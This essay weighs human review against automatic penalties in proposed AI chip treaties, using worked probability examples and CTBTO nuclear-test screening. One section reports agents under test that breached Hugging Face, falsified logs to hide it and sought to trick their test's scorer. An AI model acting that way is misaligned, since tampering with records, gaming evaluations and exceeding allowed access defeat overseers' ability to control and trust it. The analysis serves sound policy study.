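# Human review and dispute resolution before automated enforcement of AI treaties

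## What automated enforcement would be, and where human review could come in

An AI limitation agreement is a treaty in which states would accept limits on the AI systems that anyone on their territory may build. Researchers and campaigners have proposed several, but none is in force. Most proposals place the limits on the specialised chips needed to train a powerful model. Chips are physical and come from very few firms, and one state can count another's chips more easily than it can inspect another's software.

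Under automated enforcement of an AI treaty, a penalty or restriction takes effect once a set condition is met, with no further decision needed. This can happen by machine, as when a chip stops working after its permission expires, or by rule, as when a sanction returns on a fixed date unless a council votes to block it. The alternative is to add review layers, which are steps where people examine the evidence before any penalty takes effect. A treaty can combine the two, for instance by using a machine to flag a suspected breach and having a panel decide the penalty.

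### What an agreement would restrict

Training a model takes a vast number of arithmetic steps, which engineers count in floating-point operations (FLOP). *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) defends a ceiling on that number as a "pragmatic, albeit indirect, proxy" for risk. Regulators can measure the computing that goes into a model before it is finished, whereas tests of a finished model miss the failures that nobody thought to test for. The paper cites two figures from regulatory proposals, $10^{25}$ FLOP for a single training run and $10^{20}$ FLOP per second for the capacity of a cluster (a set of chips wired together to work on one job).

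An H100, the Nvidia chip commonly used to measure cluster size, performs very roughly $10^{15}$ operations per second, so a cluster at the second figure holds about 100,000 H100-equivalents. At 40 percent of capacity, it would pass $10^{25}$ FLOP in about three days. A cluster a tenth that size would need about a month.

A limit on training runs has little effect if a state can hide the chips it uses for them. The proposals therefore also require states to declare their larger stocks of chips and to keep them where others can monitor their use. An undeclared cluster would be a breach regardless of what its owner ran on it.

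### How a breach would come to light

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the monitoring measures in eight proposals. Declarations that states make when they join a treaty would bring most existing chips under control. At declared sites, the proposals rely on resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, meters on power and network traffic, monitoring devices in the chips themselves, and reruns of declared work to see whether the results match. Seven of the eight include on-site inspectors, and six include challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to a suspected site at another party's request.

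Hidden sites require other methods. Six of the proposals use satellites, five monitor electricity consumption and five protect whistleblowers. A state can do part of this alone, with its own satellites and signals interception, which arms-control treaties call national technical means. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites reliably find facilities above 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100-equivalents, and might miss smaller ones. Data centres are recognisable from above mainly by their cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten also report that Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, had located the buildings that house 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch AI looked only for large sites, and it could trace far more chips, 15.7 million, to the company that owns them. Still, much of the evidence in a real dispute would be indirect, such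 as warm air over a roof, a gap in sales records or a former employee's account.

Evidence of this kind produces an alarm, a signal that someone may have broken a treaty limit. If there was no violation, it is a false alarm. A finding of non-compliance differs from an alarm because it is a formal decision by a competent body that a party has broken the agreement.

Koopmanschap and Barten distinguish three components in any such agreement: the rules that the parties accept, the institutions that resolve disputes and penalise violations, and the technical mechanisms that verify and enforce compliance. They analyse only the technical mechanisms and set aside legal and sovereignty frictions. Fully automated enforcement would hand the institutions' work to the technical mechanisms. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest, for example, that chip designers could build in the ability to shut down a large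 cluster "remotely or automatically" once it exceeds a threshold. A remote shut-off, unlike an automatic one, still needs someone to send the command, and that person can first ask what happened.

### One case, from alarm to appeal

Suppose two invented states, Norland and Estmark, belong to a treaty that bans training runs above $10^{25}$ FLOP and requires a declaration for every cluster above 5,000 H100-equivalents. A Norland satellite photographs new cooling units on a warehouse in Estmark, and grid data suggest that the warehouse steadily draws 12 megawatts. Estmark has not declared a cluster there. Twelve megawatts would power roughly 12,000 H100-equivalents, enough to exceed the training limit in a little over three weeks.

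Under full automation, the monitoring system matches an undeclared site with a power reading above the threshold, and the chips in the building lose their permission to run that night, without anyone in either government asking what the building is.

With review layers, the alarm goes first to screening, where Norland's analysts look for an innocent explanation. The site could plausibly be a cold store for food, which also has large cooling units and draws power day and night. The analysts could close the file at this stage, but purchase records show fast networking equipment that no cold store needs, so they pass the alarm on.

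In the consultation that follows, Norland privately asks Estmark about the building. Estmark replies that it is a commercial data centre, that the operator registered it properly, and that a ministry left it out of the yearly declaration by mistake. The two governments could then settle the case with a corrected declaration and a visit, but a state with something to hide would give the same reply.

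Norland therefore requests a challenge inspection, which opens the investigation. During the investigation, the parties might agree on an interim measure, a temporary and reversible restriction such as a cap on how many of the chips may work together. The inspectors count 11,800 chips and copy the operating logs. The logs show one training run of $3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, well under the limit. However, this run continued the training of a model on which another Estmark site had already spent $8 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP.

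A panel now has to decide whether Estmark is in breach. The undeclared cluster is a plain breach. The finding on the training limit depends on whether the two runs count as one. Together they add up to $1.1 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, ten percent over the limit, though each would be legal on its own. The panel counts them together and finds Estmark in breach on both points.

The parties decide separately how to respond, and at this stage intent matters. The operator's registration papers support the claim of a clerical mistake, so the parties choose six months of resident inspectors instead of halting Estmark's chip imports. Estmark then appeals over the meaning of "training run". The appeal judges cannot undo the time the measures have already been in force, but they can lift them, and their interpretation of the phrase will guide every other party.

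People could have stopped or changed the outcome at each of these steps. If the automatic version's meters had covered training runs, it would also have needed an answer to the counting question. Whoever wrote the meters' software would have supplied that answer, perhaps years earlier and without this case in mind. Automation mostly moves human judgement in enforcement to the drafting stage. The drawback of the longer route is that it gave Estmark several chances to stall, and a cluster that size needs only about 24 days.

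### The case for automatic penalties

Speed is the argument for automated enforcement that the arithmetic best supports. If a large cluster can cross the limit in three days, a three-week consultation will end after the model exists, and its owner may have copied it elsewhere by then. Al Ramiah and colleagues compare a built-in cap on FLOP to an employer withholding income tax before paying wages, and a fine on a data centre to a tax office recovering an underpayment afterwards. They want forbidden training to be "logistically and technically infeasible" as well as illegal.

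Automatic penalties are also more credible. "Governance without enforcement is ignored," as Al Ramiah and colleagues put it, and a penalty that officials can waive is weaker enforcement than one they cannot. A government tempted to cheat will ask whether the others would punish it, given what they sell to it and what else they want from it. If the penalty follows without a decision, it no longer depends on their willingness to impose it.

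The remaining argument is that states can block penalties politically. Many international bodies decide by positive consensus, meaning a decision passes only if no member objects, so an accused state or a single ally can stop a penalty. This is a practical concern because the states most able to break an AI treaty are also among those with the most diplomatic influence.

These arguments support different designs. The blocking argument supports taking the decision away from the accused and its friends, which an independent panel would do as well as a machine. The speed argument supports stopping the computing quickly, which is possible without punishing anyone. In the regime that Koopmanschap and Barten treat as technically sufficient, operators power off hardware wherever verification cannot give assurance, and inspectors keep checking that it stays off. This is a precaution and can come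 before any finding of guilt. Only the credibility argument supports a penalty that no person can stop, and it holds only as long as the alarms are right.

### The case for review

They will not always be right. As the cold store example shows, a violation and an innocent building can produce the same reading, and more readings from the same sensor may not distinguish them, so someone has to find a different kind of evidence.

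Even perfect sensors would not remove ambiguity from a treaty. In the Estmark case, everyone agreed on the numbers but disagreed about what the treaty meant. The rule would also have to change over time. Al Ramiah and colleagues expect better algorithms to reduce the computing that a dangerous model needs, and they propose that an expert panel meet regularly to revise the thresholds. Each revision would produce hard cases, such as a run that was legal when it began but is over the new limit.

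Intent is even harder to infer from a meter. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* describes a recent incident in which nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI models penetrated the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. No government had ordered it. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution told VOA that AI incidents fall into two categories, with accidents or unexpected behaviour during research in one and deliberate attacks in the other. A treaty would presumably treat the two differently, but they can look the same from outside. An automatic check that relies on a cluster's own records is also only as reliable as those records, and in this incident the software under test had tampered with them.

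Escalation is the most serious worry. The newsletter aisafetychina summarises a Chinese scholar's warning that one side could misread a malfunctioning AI system as a deliberate attack. An automated penalty could be misread in the same way. If a treaty mechanism switched off a rival's data centres without notice, officials there would have to decide within hours whether they faced a penalty, a fault or the start of an attack. Talking to them first makes that mistake less likely, but it also gives a state that is violating the treaty time to finish its training run. Defenders of review have to accept some of that risk.

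### Where diplomacy stands in late 2026

As of late November 2026, no AI treaty with automatic enforcement is in force. The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have a series of talks and a promise of a warning channel.

US and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, and later that year Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva channel then lapsed when the administration changed in Washington, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the current round began in September, during the two countries' trade consultations. During Xi's state visit that month, the governments agreed to continue the dialogue, with another round in November, and to set up a communication channel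 for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026).

The White House gave no starting date for the channel and did not specify which incidents would justify its use or what each side would tell the other, as the Greek outlet InfoCom reported in *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need a domestic system requiring companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other.

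The November summit in Shenzhen did little to change this. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reported that Trump told the meeting the United States opposes any "globalist" regulation of AI, and that the details of the channel were still to come. A day later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the two presidents had agreed on human involvement in any military decision that uses AI, according to Reuters in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That principle concerns the use of weapons and doesn't settle how a limit on AI development would be enforced.

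None of these accounts mentions a dispute procedure. The channel would hardly need one yet, since neither government has accepted a limit that the other could accuse it of breaking. At most, the channel could become the consultation stage of a later agreement.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six technology executives signed on 29 September, is domestic, voluntary and legally unenforceable. Hindustan Times, in *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, describes a single page with four layers of control: monitoring of models inside the company, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord creates no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. Press accounts of the text report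 no penalty for a company that falls short and no procedure for settling disagreements. If an auditor found a fault and the company denied it, the question would go to a committee of its own board.

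## False alarms, missed violations and the cost of waiting

How far an alarm can be trusted depends on both the quality of the sensor and how rare violations are. Suppose monitors carry out 10,000 site checks in a year and two of the sites are in breach. The sensor raises an alarm at 95 percent of violating sites (its sensitivity) and at 0.5 percent of innocent ones (its false-alarm rate). These figures are invented and probably overstate how accurate a real sensor would be.

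The two violators produce 1.9 alarms on average. The 9,998 innocent sites produce about 50. An alarm is therefore right about 4 percent of the time, which is what Bayes' rule gives for the probability of a violation $V$ after an alarm $A$:

$$P(V \mid A) = \frac{0.95 \times 0.0002}{0.95 \times 0.0002 + 0.005 \times 0.9998} \approx 0.04$$

An automatic penalty on every alarm would hit about 50 innocent sites a year to catch two guilty ones. For even half the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one innocent site in 5,300. If 200 of the 10,000 sites were in breach, about 80 percent of the same sensor's alarms would be correct. Alarms therefore become less reliable as the treaty deters more violations.

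### What further checks add, and what they lose

A second and third check change the picture quickly, provided they look at different evidence.

| Stage | Violating sites still flagged | Innocent sites still flagged | Chance that a flagged site is in breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| First alarm (95% sensitivity, 0.5% false alarms) | 1.90 | 50 | 4% |
| Second check (90%, 5%) | 1.71 | 2.5 | 41% |
| Third check (90%, 2%) | 1.54 | 0.05 | 97% |

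Each check multiplies the odds of a violation by its sensitivity divided by its false-alarm rate. The first alarm multiplies them by 190, the second check by 18 and the third by 45, raising the odds from 1 in 5,000 to about 31 to 1.

The second column shows that only $0.95 \times 0.9 \times 0.9$, or 77 percent, of real violations pass all three checks. Nearly one violator in four therefore escapes enforcement, compared with one in twenty if the first alarm were enough to trigger it.

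Designers can also set up checks so that any one of them is enough to raise an alarm. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six "largely independent" layers of verification, from security features inside chips to whistleblower programmes, each of which could in principle verify compliance on its own. Two sensors like the one above, set up this way, would catch 99.75 percent of violations and produce about 100 false alarms a year. It seems sensible to open a case when any one check raises an alarm, but to require agreement between checks before imposing a penalty.

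None of this holds if the checks share the same error. Suppose that 40 of the 50 false alarms come from cold stores, and that the second and third checks also measure heat, so each flags 90 percent of the cold stores again. After three rounds, about 32 innocent sites and 1.5 guilty ones are still flagged, so a flagged site has less than a 5 percent chance of being in breach. A panel that saw three instruments agree might well believe the 97 percent figure. A violator could also cause a shared error on purpose by falsifying a single log that several checks rely on. OpenAI likewise concluded in its technical report on the Hugging Face breach that each security objective needs several overlapping controls that don't depend on one another.

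### Where AI monitoring would go wrong

Nobody can yet replace the invented 0.5 percent with a measured rate, because many of the technologies Baker and colleagues describe do not exist or have never been seriously tested. But their analysis of compute accounting shows where false alarms would come from.

In compute accounting, an inspector estimates how much computing a data centre did and checks that the work its operator declared adds up to nearly that total. A large gap could be due to a forbidden training run. But the inspector can't simply read a chip's rate of computation from a meter. Depending on the task and how well engineers have tuned it, a chip may run at anything from under 1 percent to around 90 percent of its theoretical capacity.

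One method is to count the hours for which the chips were active and ask how many of those hours the declared work explains:

$$\text{hours explained} = \frac{\text{declared operations}}{\text{peak operations per hour} \times \text{assumed utilisation}}$$

The inspector has to set the assumed utilisation high. If it were low, a skilled cheat could finish the declared work early and use the spare hours in secret. But an honest operator with ordinary engineers then can't account for all its hours. Suppose the Estmark data centre, with about 12,000 H100-equivalents, complies with the treaty and runs for a month at 35 percent utilisation, while the inspector assumes 50 percent. The declared work explains only 70 percent of its 8.6 million chip-hours, and Estmark can't prove from its records that the rest were used legitimately. The missing 2.6 million would be enough for about $4.7 \times 10^{24}$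 FLOP, and in a little over two months the gap would reach the treaty's training limit.

Baker and colleagues suggest two remedies for this problem. The inspector could assume a utilisation that good engineers achieve (about 50 percent is already common in training) instead of a large overestimate, or could help the operator reach the assumed figure. Helping means transferring technology, which has political drawbacks. Simply lowering the figure replaces false alarms with missed violations. If the inspector assumes 35 percent, the honest operator passes, but so does a violator that achieves 50 percent and has almost a third of its hours free.

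Estimating operations from electricity use has its own errors. The relation between power and computation varies with the type of arithmetic, the cooling and the wear on the chips. While training Llama 3, Meta saw throughput vary by 1 to 2 percent with the time of day. Training programs also often repeat calculations instead of storing the results, so the hardware does more operations than the declared model needs, and an inspector who doesn't allow for this will find excess computation at an honest site. A third approach compares the pattern of power use with the pattern expected from the declared work. An operator that has just improved its algorithm could fail that test, and a cheat might pass it by compressing a job into fewer hours while preserving its pattern.

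In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) also doubt that monitors could identify a chip's activity from its power consumption when the suspect is a well-resourced state. They worry more about violations that monitors would miss. Developers are learning to spread one training run over several sites, so clusters of perhaps 5,000 chips, each too ordinary to attract attention, could train a model together. Scher and Thiergart also expect hidden data centres to be hard to detect, and would rather track chips from the factory onwards than search for buildings.

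### When a review is worth the delay

Whether more checking is worth the time it gives violators depends on losses that we can at least write down. Let $p$ be the probability that a flagged site is in breach, given the evidence so far, and let $C$ be the loss from a wrongful penalty. Penalising at once has an expected loss of $(1-p)C$.

Suppose instead that people review the case first. They clear a share $q$ of the false alarms, so the expected cost of wrongful penalties falls to $(1-p)(1-q)C$. If the site is in breach, however, it does harm $h$ on each of the $t$ days that the review takes. The reviewers may also clear it by mistake, with probability $r$, and then it does a further harm $L$ because nobody ever stops it. The review itself costs $k$. Comparing the two totals, review is better when

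$$(1-p)\,q\,C > p\,(ht + rL) + k$$

The left side is the wrongful punishment that review prevents, and the right side is what the review costs.

In this example, two flagged sites have failed the second check above, so $p$ is 0.41, and the decision is whether to wait for the third check, which clears 98 percent of false alarms and misses 10 percent of violators. The money figures are again invented.

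| Amounts in millions of dollars | Slow harm | Fast harm |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a wrongful penalty, $C$ | 100 | 100 |
| Harm per day of delay, $h$ | 0.2 | 100 |
| Days of review, $t$ | 30 | 3 |
| Harm if never stopped, $L$ | 50 | 500 |
| Cost of the review, $k$ | 2 | 2 |
| Left side of the rule | 58 | 58 |
| Right side of the rule | 6.5 | 145.5 |
| Better choice | Review | Immediate penalty |

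The slow case could be an undeclared cluster that serves ordinary customers, where the main harm is that other states stop trusting declarations. A month of review does little harm there, and an immediate penalty makes sense only if $p$ exceeds 88 percent. The fast case resembles the cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents that could pass the training limit in three days. In that case, an immediate penalty makes sense once $p$ exceeds 21 percent, and a review would be worthwhile only if it finished within about 21 hours.

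Even when harm is fast, the system should check again, quickly, before acting on a first alarm. At that stage $p$ is only 4 percent, and the two remaining checks would together clear 99.9 percent of false alarms and miss 19 percent of violators. With the costs of the fast case and three days for both checks, the left side is 96 and the right side is about 18.

That answer depends heavily on $L$. If the harm of never stopping the violator is above roughly 11 billion dollars, an immediate penalty is the better choice even at 4 percent. People who fear that an uncontrolled AI system could kill millions would put $L$ far higher, and could reasonably accept dozens of wrongful shutdowns a year. The usual reply is that the estimate of $C$ is also too low, because a state that suffers several wrongful shutdowns may leave the treaty or mistake one of them for an attack. Nobody has observed either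 harm, and the disagreement is about how large they are, so better sensors won't settle it.

Baker and colleagues estimate that, for most methods, detecting violations several times faster raises the cost by about the same factor. They also doubt that saving a few hours matters if clarification and political deliberation take days. In that case, diplomacy would take up most of $t$. The rule also compares only two options. A third, a temporary halt without penalty, could reduce $h$ while the reviewers work.

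### What people knew, and when, in the Hugging Face breach

Besides a high $p$, imposing a penalty requires someone to establish that a breach occurred, who was responsible and whether they meant it. Investigators may establish these facts weeks apart. The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face by agents that OpenAI was testing is a useful case because the companies have published dates for each step.

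The earliest warnings came before the breach. Metz and Stone reported in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that an internal OpenAI team had noticed in late May that models under test were reaching the open internet. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff traced the activity to a test of the models' hacking skills and advised that the test could continue. In the decision rule, $r$ represents this kind of error, in which a review clears a real problem. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) is harsh about such missed warnings, and OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Still, it's hard to judge the staff's decision without knowing how many similar alarms had turned out to be harmless.

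The agents compromised Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July, and did much of the work within 13 hours. The company detected and contained the intrusion. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, attributed the attack to an autonomous AI system, but the company could not identify the model behind it.

On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. Two days later OpenAI's monitoring raised another alarm, but nobody there connected it with the breach. The connection emerged on 20 July, when OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored and asked Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack. OpenAI publicly named its own models on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026).

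For at least four days, the victim could prove an attack but did not know whom to accuse. An automatic penalty during that time would have had no target or would have relied on a guess. Two companies worked out who was responsible by voluntarily comparing evidence, which rival governments might be much slower to do.

Explaining the agents' motives took longer still. OpenAI's July statement described models fixated on obtaining the solutions to their test. Hugging Face had drawn a similar conclusion in its own timeline, which Schneier quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). On 26 August, after six days of work at OpenAI's premises, the research organisations METR and Redwood Research published an independent analysis, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). In a summary published the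 next day under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) reported that the agents' most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. Their other reasons included looking for solutions to particular tasks.

That correction came more than six weeks after the breach, even though the investigators had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning, which a treaty inspector could hardly count on having. OpenAI had also asked them to examine 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), a period that excludes the warnings in May and June.

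Knowing why the agents acted as they did doesn't settle who was to blame. WTOP News' *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (2026) quotes Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, who objects that people chose to switch off the safeguards and that talk of a rogue AI takes pressure off the company. Other experts thought it more important that the models had caused so much trouble without human direction. A treaty panel would have the same argument about a state whose companies had lost control of an agent.

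### Punishing on a noisy signal

Economists studying cartels examined punishment based on uncertain evidence long before AI treaties. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, model firms that agree to restrict output to keep prices high. Each firm can see the market price but not how much the others produce. The price falls when a member cheats, but also when demand is weak.

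Such a cartel can enforce its own agreement. Whenever the price drops below a set level, every firm raises its output for a fixed period, which ruins profits for all of them, and then they all restrict output again. If the scheme works, no firm cheats, so every price war is triggered by bad luck. The firms know this but have to go through with the price war anyway, because a firm that expected forgiveness after a low price would start to cheat.

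This is a real argument for automatic penalties. It implies that deterrence may normally require some undeserved punishment, and that officials who waive a penalty because the accused is probably innocent can destroy the deterrent even if they are right about the case. But the firms in the model have no way to find out more. An inspector who can enter the building can find out more, so a cartel with such an inspector would need fewer price wars.

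A stripped-down version of the reasoning shows how much this matters. Let $g$ be what a state gains by cheating and $X$ the penalty. A violator receives the penalty with probability $\beta$ and an honest state with probability $\alpha$. Cheating does not pay if $(\beta - \alpha)X$ is at least $g$, so the smallest penalty that deters is

$$X = \frac{g}{\beta - \alpha}$$

In the earlier example, if the penalty follows the first alarm, $\beta$ is 0.95 and $\alpha$ is 0.005, so the penalty must be about 1.06 times the gain. If it follows only after all three checks, $\beta$ falls to 0.77 and $\alpha$ to 0.000005, and the penalty must be about 1.3 times the gain. Making the penalty roughly a quarter heavier makes up for the violators that the extra checks let through, while innocent sites are penalized a thousand times less often.

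The result assumes that other states can raise the penalty and that waiting does not increase $g$. Both assumptions are doubtful for a large power that could complete a valuable model during the review. If the model is worth more to that state than any penalty it expects, the checks have to be fast enough to stop the training run.

*Green Porter model and APS1986* (yyasuda, 2010) quotes the economist David Pearce, who explains that punishing less severely over a wider range of signals is generally inefficient because the wider range separates good behaviour from bad less well. This is a reason for a treaty not to impose a small automatic fine for every odd reading, since most of the fines would fall on honest operators. A heavy penalty reserved for clear evidence would deter violations just as well at a lower cost, if the parties would really impose it.

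### Violators who stay ambiguous, and accusers who file too often

Baker and colleagues assume that a rational violator picks the method monitors are least likely to notice, so a regime's overall chance of detection is close to that of its weakest check. The Bayes example instead treated violators as if they cheated at random. If monitors would catch 99 percent of hidden clusters but only 40 percent of secret runs at declared sites, a careful violator will use a declared site, so the calculation should use 40 percent.

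A state violating the treaty will also want its conduct to look like an honest failing. Poor utilisation is a plausible excuse, because many honest operators have unexplained chip-hours. An offer of engineering help could serve as a test. An inefficient operator would save on electricity by accepting, while one with something to hide would have a reason to refuse, as would one protecting trade secrets. A state could also divide a violation between a small hidden cluster and undeclared work at a known one, keeping each part below the size that draws attention. Baker and colleagues suggest a safety margin against this, for example by setting the threshold for each check at half the amount that matters.

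Repeated ambiguous incidents make a disguised violation easier to detect if someone keeps a record of them. Suppose each incident is three times as likely at a violating site as at an honest one. If the initial odds of a violation are 1 in 5,000, a single incident hardly changes them, but eight raise the probability to about 57 percent, provided that one faulty meter didn't cause all eight. Baker and colleagues mention partial or occasional penalties as a way to discourage a state from building a serious violation out of many ambiguous incidents. By Pearce's reasoning, it would be better to wait and act on the accumulated evidence, unless the harm would occur before enough incidents could accumulate.

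Accusers can abuse a review too. Suppose reviewers can handle 60 cases a year, enough for the 52 alarms in the example, and a government files 100 complaints against its rivals. By the end of the year 92 cases are waiting, and a new one will take about a year and a half to reach the front. A violator has a strong incentive to do this because the backlog delays its own case. If the reviewers hurry to clear the backlog, they will wrongly dismiss more real violations and uphold more false alarms, which worsens $r$ and $q$ instead of $t$.

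Baker and colleagues describe a smaller version of this problem in whistleblower programmes, where employees may invent accusations to collect a reward. They propose paying only when independent evidence confirms the claim. A treaty could similarly charge governments whose complaints repeatedly fail, but this would also discourage poor states from reporting honest suspicions. Reviewing cases in order of likely harm instead of date would keep urgent ones from waiting, but someone would have to rank them before any investigation, based on little more than the alarm.

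## Human screening of automatic alarms

Since 1999, analysts in Vienna have screened the output of a worldwide alarm system every day for signs of secret nuclear tests. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty would ban nuclear tests of any size. The CTBTO, the organisation preparing for the treaty, runs stations that record seismic waves, underwater sound, low-frequency sound in the air and traces of radioactive material. Its International Data Centre turns the recordings into lists of events for governments to examine. This is probably the closest working model for the screening stage of an AI treaty, and there are published figures on how often the software is wrong.

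### From sensor data to a reviewed bulletin

The software first picks out signals at each station. It then groups signals from different stations that could share a source, and estimates the source's time, location and size. Each group becomes an "event", which may be an earthquake, a quarry blast or nothing at all. The CTBTO's *Waveform data processing and analysis* describes three automatic lists of events, each using data that arrived too late for the one before. The totals below come from Qorbani, Wang and colleagues, in *25 Years of Seismic, Hydroacoustic, and Infrasound Data Analysis at the CTBTO*.

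| List | Produced by | Timing | Events, June 1999 to May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Event List 1 | Software | 1 hour after the data | |
| Standard Event List 2 | Software | 4 hours | |
| Standard Event List 3 | Software | 6 hours | 1,270,000 |
| Late Event Bulletin | Analysts, who save every event they accept | During review | 945,000 |
| Reviewed Event Bulletin | Analysts, after a minimum standard for station evidence | Within 10 days now, 2 days once the treaty is in force | 760,000 |

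Analysts review every event on the third list. They delete the ones that never happened, reassign signals that the software attached to the wrong event, and separate events that it merged. They also search the recordings for events it missed. Rambolamanana, Wang and colleagues (2023) found that about 20 percent of the events analysts save were not on the automatic list. If that share held throughout, some 756,000 of the saved events came from the automatic list, and analysts deleted or merged about 40 percent of the events on it.

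The one-hour list, the earliest, is worse. In *Expert-Guided Class-Conditional Goodness-of-Fit Scores for Interpretable Classification with Informative Missingness*, Cohen, Steinberg and colleagues (2026) examined 587,407 events from that list between 2013 and 2023, and 58 percent had no match among the events that analysts later accepted. None of these counts separates the events that analysts corrected from those they left unchanged.

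Cohen and colleagues also explain that the software builds an event using only the stations that detected something, while analysts consider which other stations should have detected an event of that size in that place. If those stations detected nothing, the analysts count that as evidence against the event. The researchers built this check into a simple classifier and set it to keep 95 percent of real events. It rejected 59 percent of false events, compared with 30 percent for a similar classifier without the check. For every 1,000 events on the one-hour list, it would remove about 345 false ones and about 21 real ones. The researchers kept location out of the final decision rule because a state planning a test could exploit a filter that was stricter in some places than others.

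A list of events reviewed by analysts can have almost no false alarms and still be very incomplete. *Signal-based Bayesian Seismic Monitoring* (2017) tested several systems against a reference list of events in the western United States. On the third automatic list, 51 percent of the events were real. Nearly all the events in the analysts' bulletin were real, but it contained only 9 percent of the reference events. Many of the missing ones were probably too small to matter for a test ban. Even so, we can't tell from the analysts' decisions alone which events they overlooked. Ali and Alamneh report in *Evaluating the Contribution of Scanning Processes* that analysts now use a machine-learning tool to suggest events that both they and the main software may have missed.

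According to Qorbani and colleagues, the unit lacks the capacity for at least 20 percent of its work and often needs two outside helpers. New stations have added more small events, while the number of analysts has barely grown. The treaty would give them two days, a fifth of the time they have now.

After the analysts finish, software tries to remove natural events, using features such as depth and the relative strength of different waves. Villagrán, Mialle and Graham expect it to clear about 32 percent of events in the reviewed bulletin. Another 35 percent are below magnitude 3.5, too small for the software to test, and 19 percent lack enough data. The remaining 14 percent are tested but not cleared. Every event that isn't cleared stays on a list of potentially suspicious events, so being on the list is very weak grounds for suspicion.

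### Who decides what an event was

The data centre never says whether an event was a nuclear test. *Small Earthquake Near Russian Test Site Leads to U.S. Charges of Cheating* (Sykes, 1997) reports that the United States and some other countries insisted on this during the treaty negotiations. Governments receive the raw and analysed data and draw their own conclusions, using their own satellites and sensors if they have them.

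*Enforcing the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (Chalmers and Wingo, 2024) describes what a government can do if it suspects another state of a nuclear test. It can ask that state directly, and the state must answer within 48 hours. It can also ask the head of the treaty's technical staff for information, or ask the 51-member Executive Council to obtain an explanation, which should reach the government within 96 hours. A further option is an on-site inspection, which needs 30 yes votes in the Council, so 22 members can block it by voting no or abstaining. Measures against a violator need two-thirds support.

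This procedure has never been used. The treaty can't enter into force until 44 named states have ratified it, and several have not. The stations work and the technical staff have rehearsed inspections in the field, but there is no Executive Council, so no government has had to persuade 29 others that a signal justifies entering another state's territory. Nobody knows how much proof they would want. The US National Academy of Sciences conceded that the requirement might be too high for the Council ever to approve an inspection.

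The clause on consultation and clarification is also vague. States "should, whenever possible, first make every effort" to resolve a concern, but the clause doesn't define when that is impossible or how much effort is enough. The vague wording hides a disagreement among the negotiators. Israel, India and Pakistan wanted consultation to be compulsory before the Council considered an inspection. Others feared that consultation would use up the days in which inspectors could still find short-lived traces of an explosion. Under the compromise, a state can request an inspection without consulting first, provided it explains why.

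Chalmers and Wingo raise other questions the text leaves open, such as what information the technical staff should hand over and what they could clarify in the 96 hours before the Council must vote. A working group began drafting guidelines and template letters in 2002 but shelved them a year later. An AI treaty that copied this clause would lead to the same argument, with a suspect training run in place of the short-lived traces.

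### The Kara Sea event of August 1997

The monitoring network's best-known false alarm came while it was still a prototype. Early on 16 August 1997, a small tremor occurred near Novaya Zemlya, the Arctic islands where the Soviet Union had tested nuclear weapons. Smith (1997), in *U.S. Officials Acted Hastily In Nuclear Test Accusation*, reports that within about an hour, computers at the prototype data centre in Virginia had placed the tremor at sea, more than 60 miles from the islands.

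US intelligence was already watching the site. Satellite photographs showed equipment going into the ground with cables attached, and one analyst told Smith that it looked just like preparations for past tests. On 18 August an interagency committee of about ten specialists, chaired by the CIA, re-examined the seismic data. They discarded readings from Russia and Sweden because the sensors were not properly calibrated, and concluded that the event was probably at sea but could have been at the test site. The alert sent to policymakers omitted this doubt and placed the event at the site. It also contained the coordinates of an earlier Russian test, which someone had entered by mistake.

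The State Department summoned the Russian ambassador, and the senior US diplomat in Moscow delivered a formal complaint. On 21 August Frode Ringdal, the director of the Norwegian seismological centre NORSAR, faxed the Pentagon to say that the event was offshore and at least 100 kilometres from the test site. A week later the Washington Times reported that US officials suspected a Russian test. Russia's atomic energy minister, Viktor Mikhailov, replied the same day that it had been "an ordinary earthquake" (Jamestown Foundation, *Moscow Denies Nuclear Test*, 1997). Russia also demanded an apology, according to RFE/RL.

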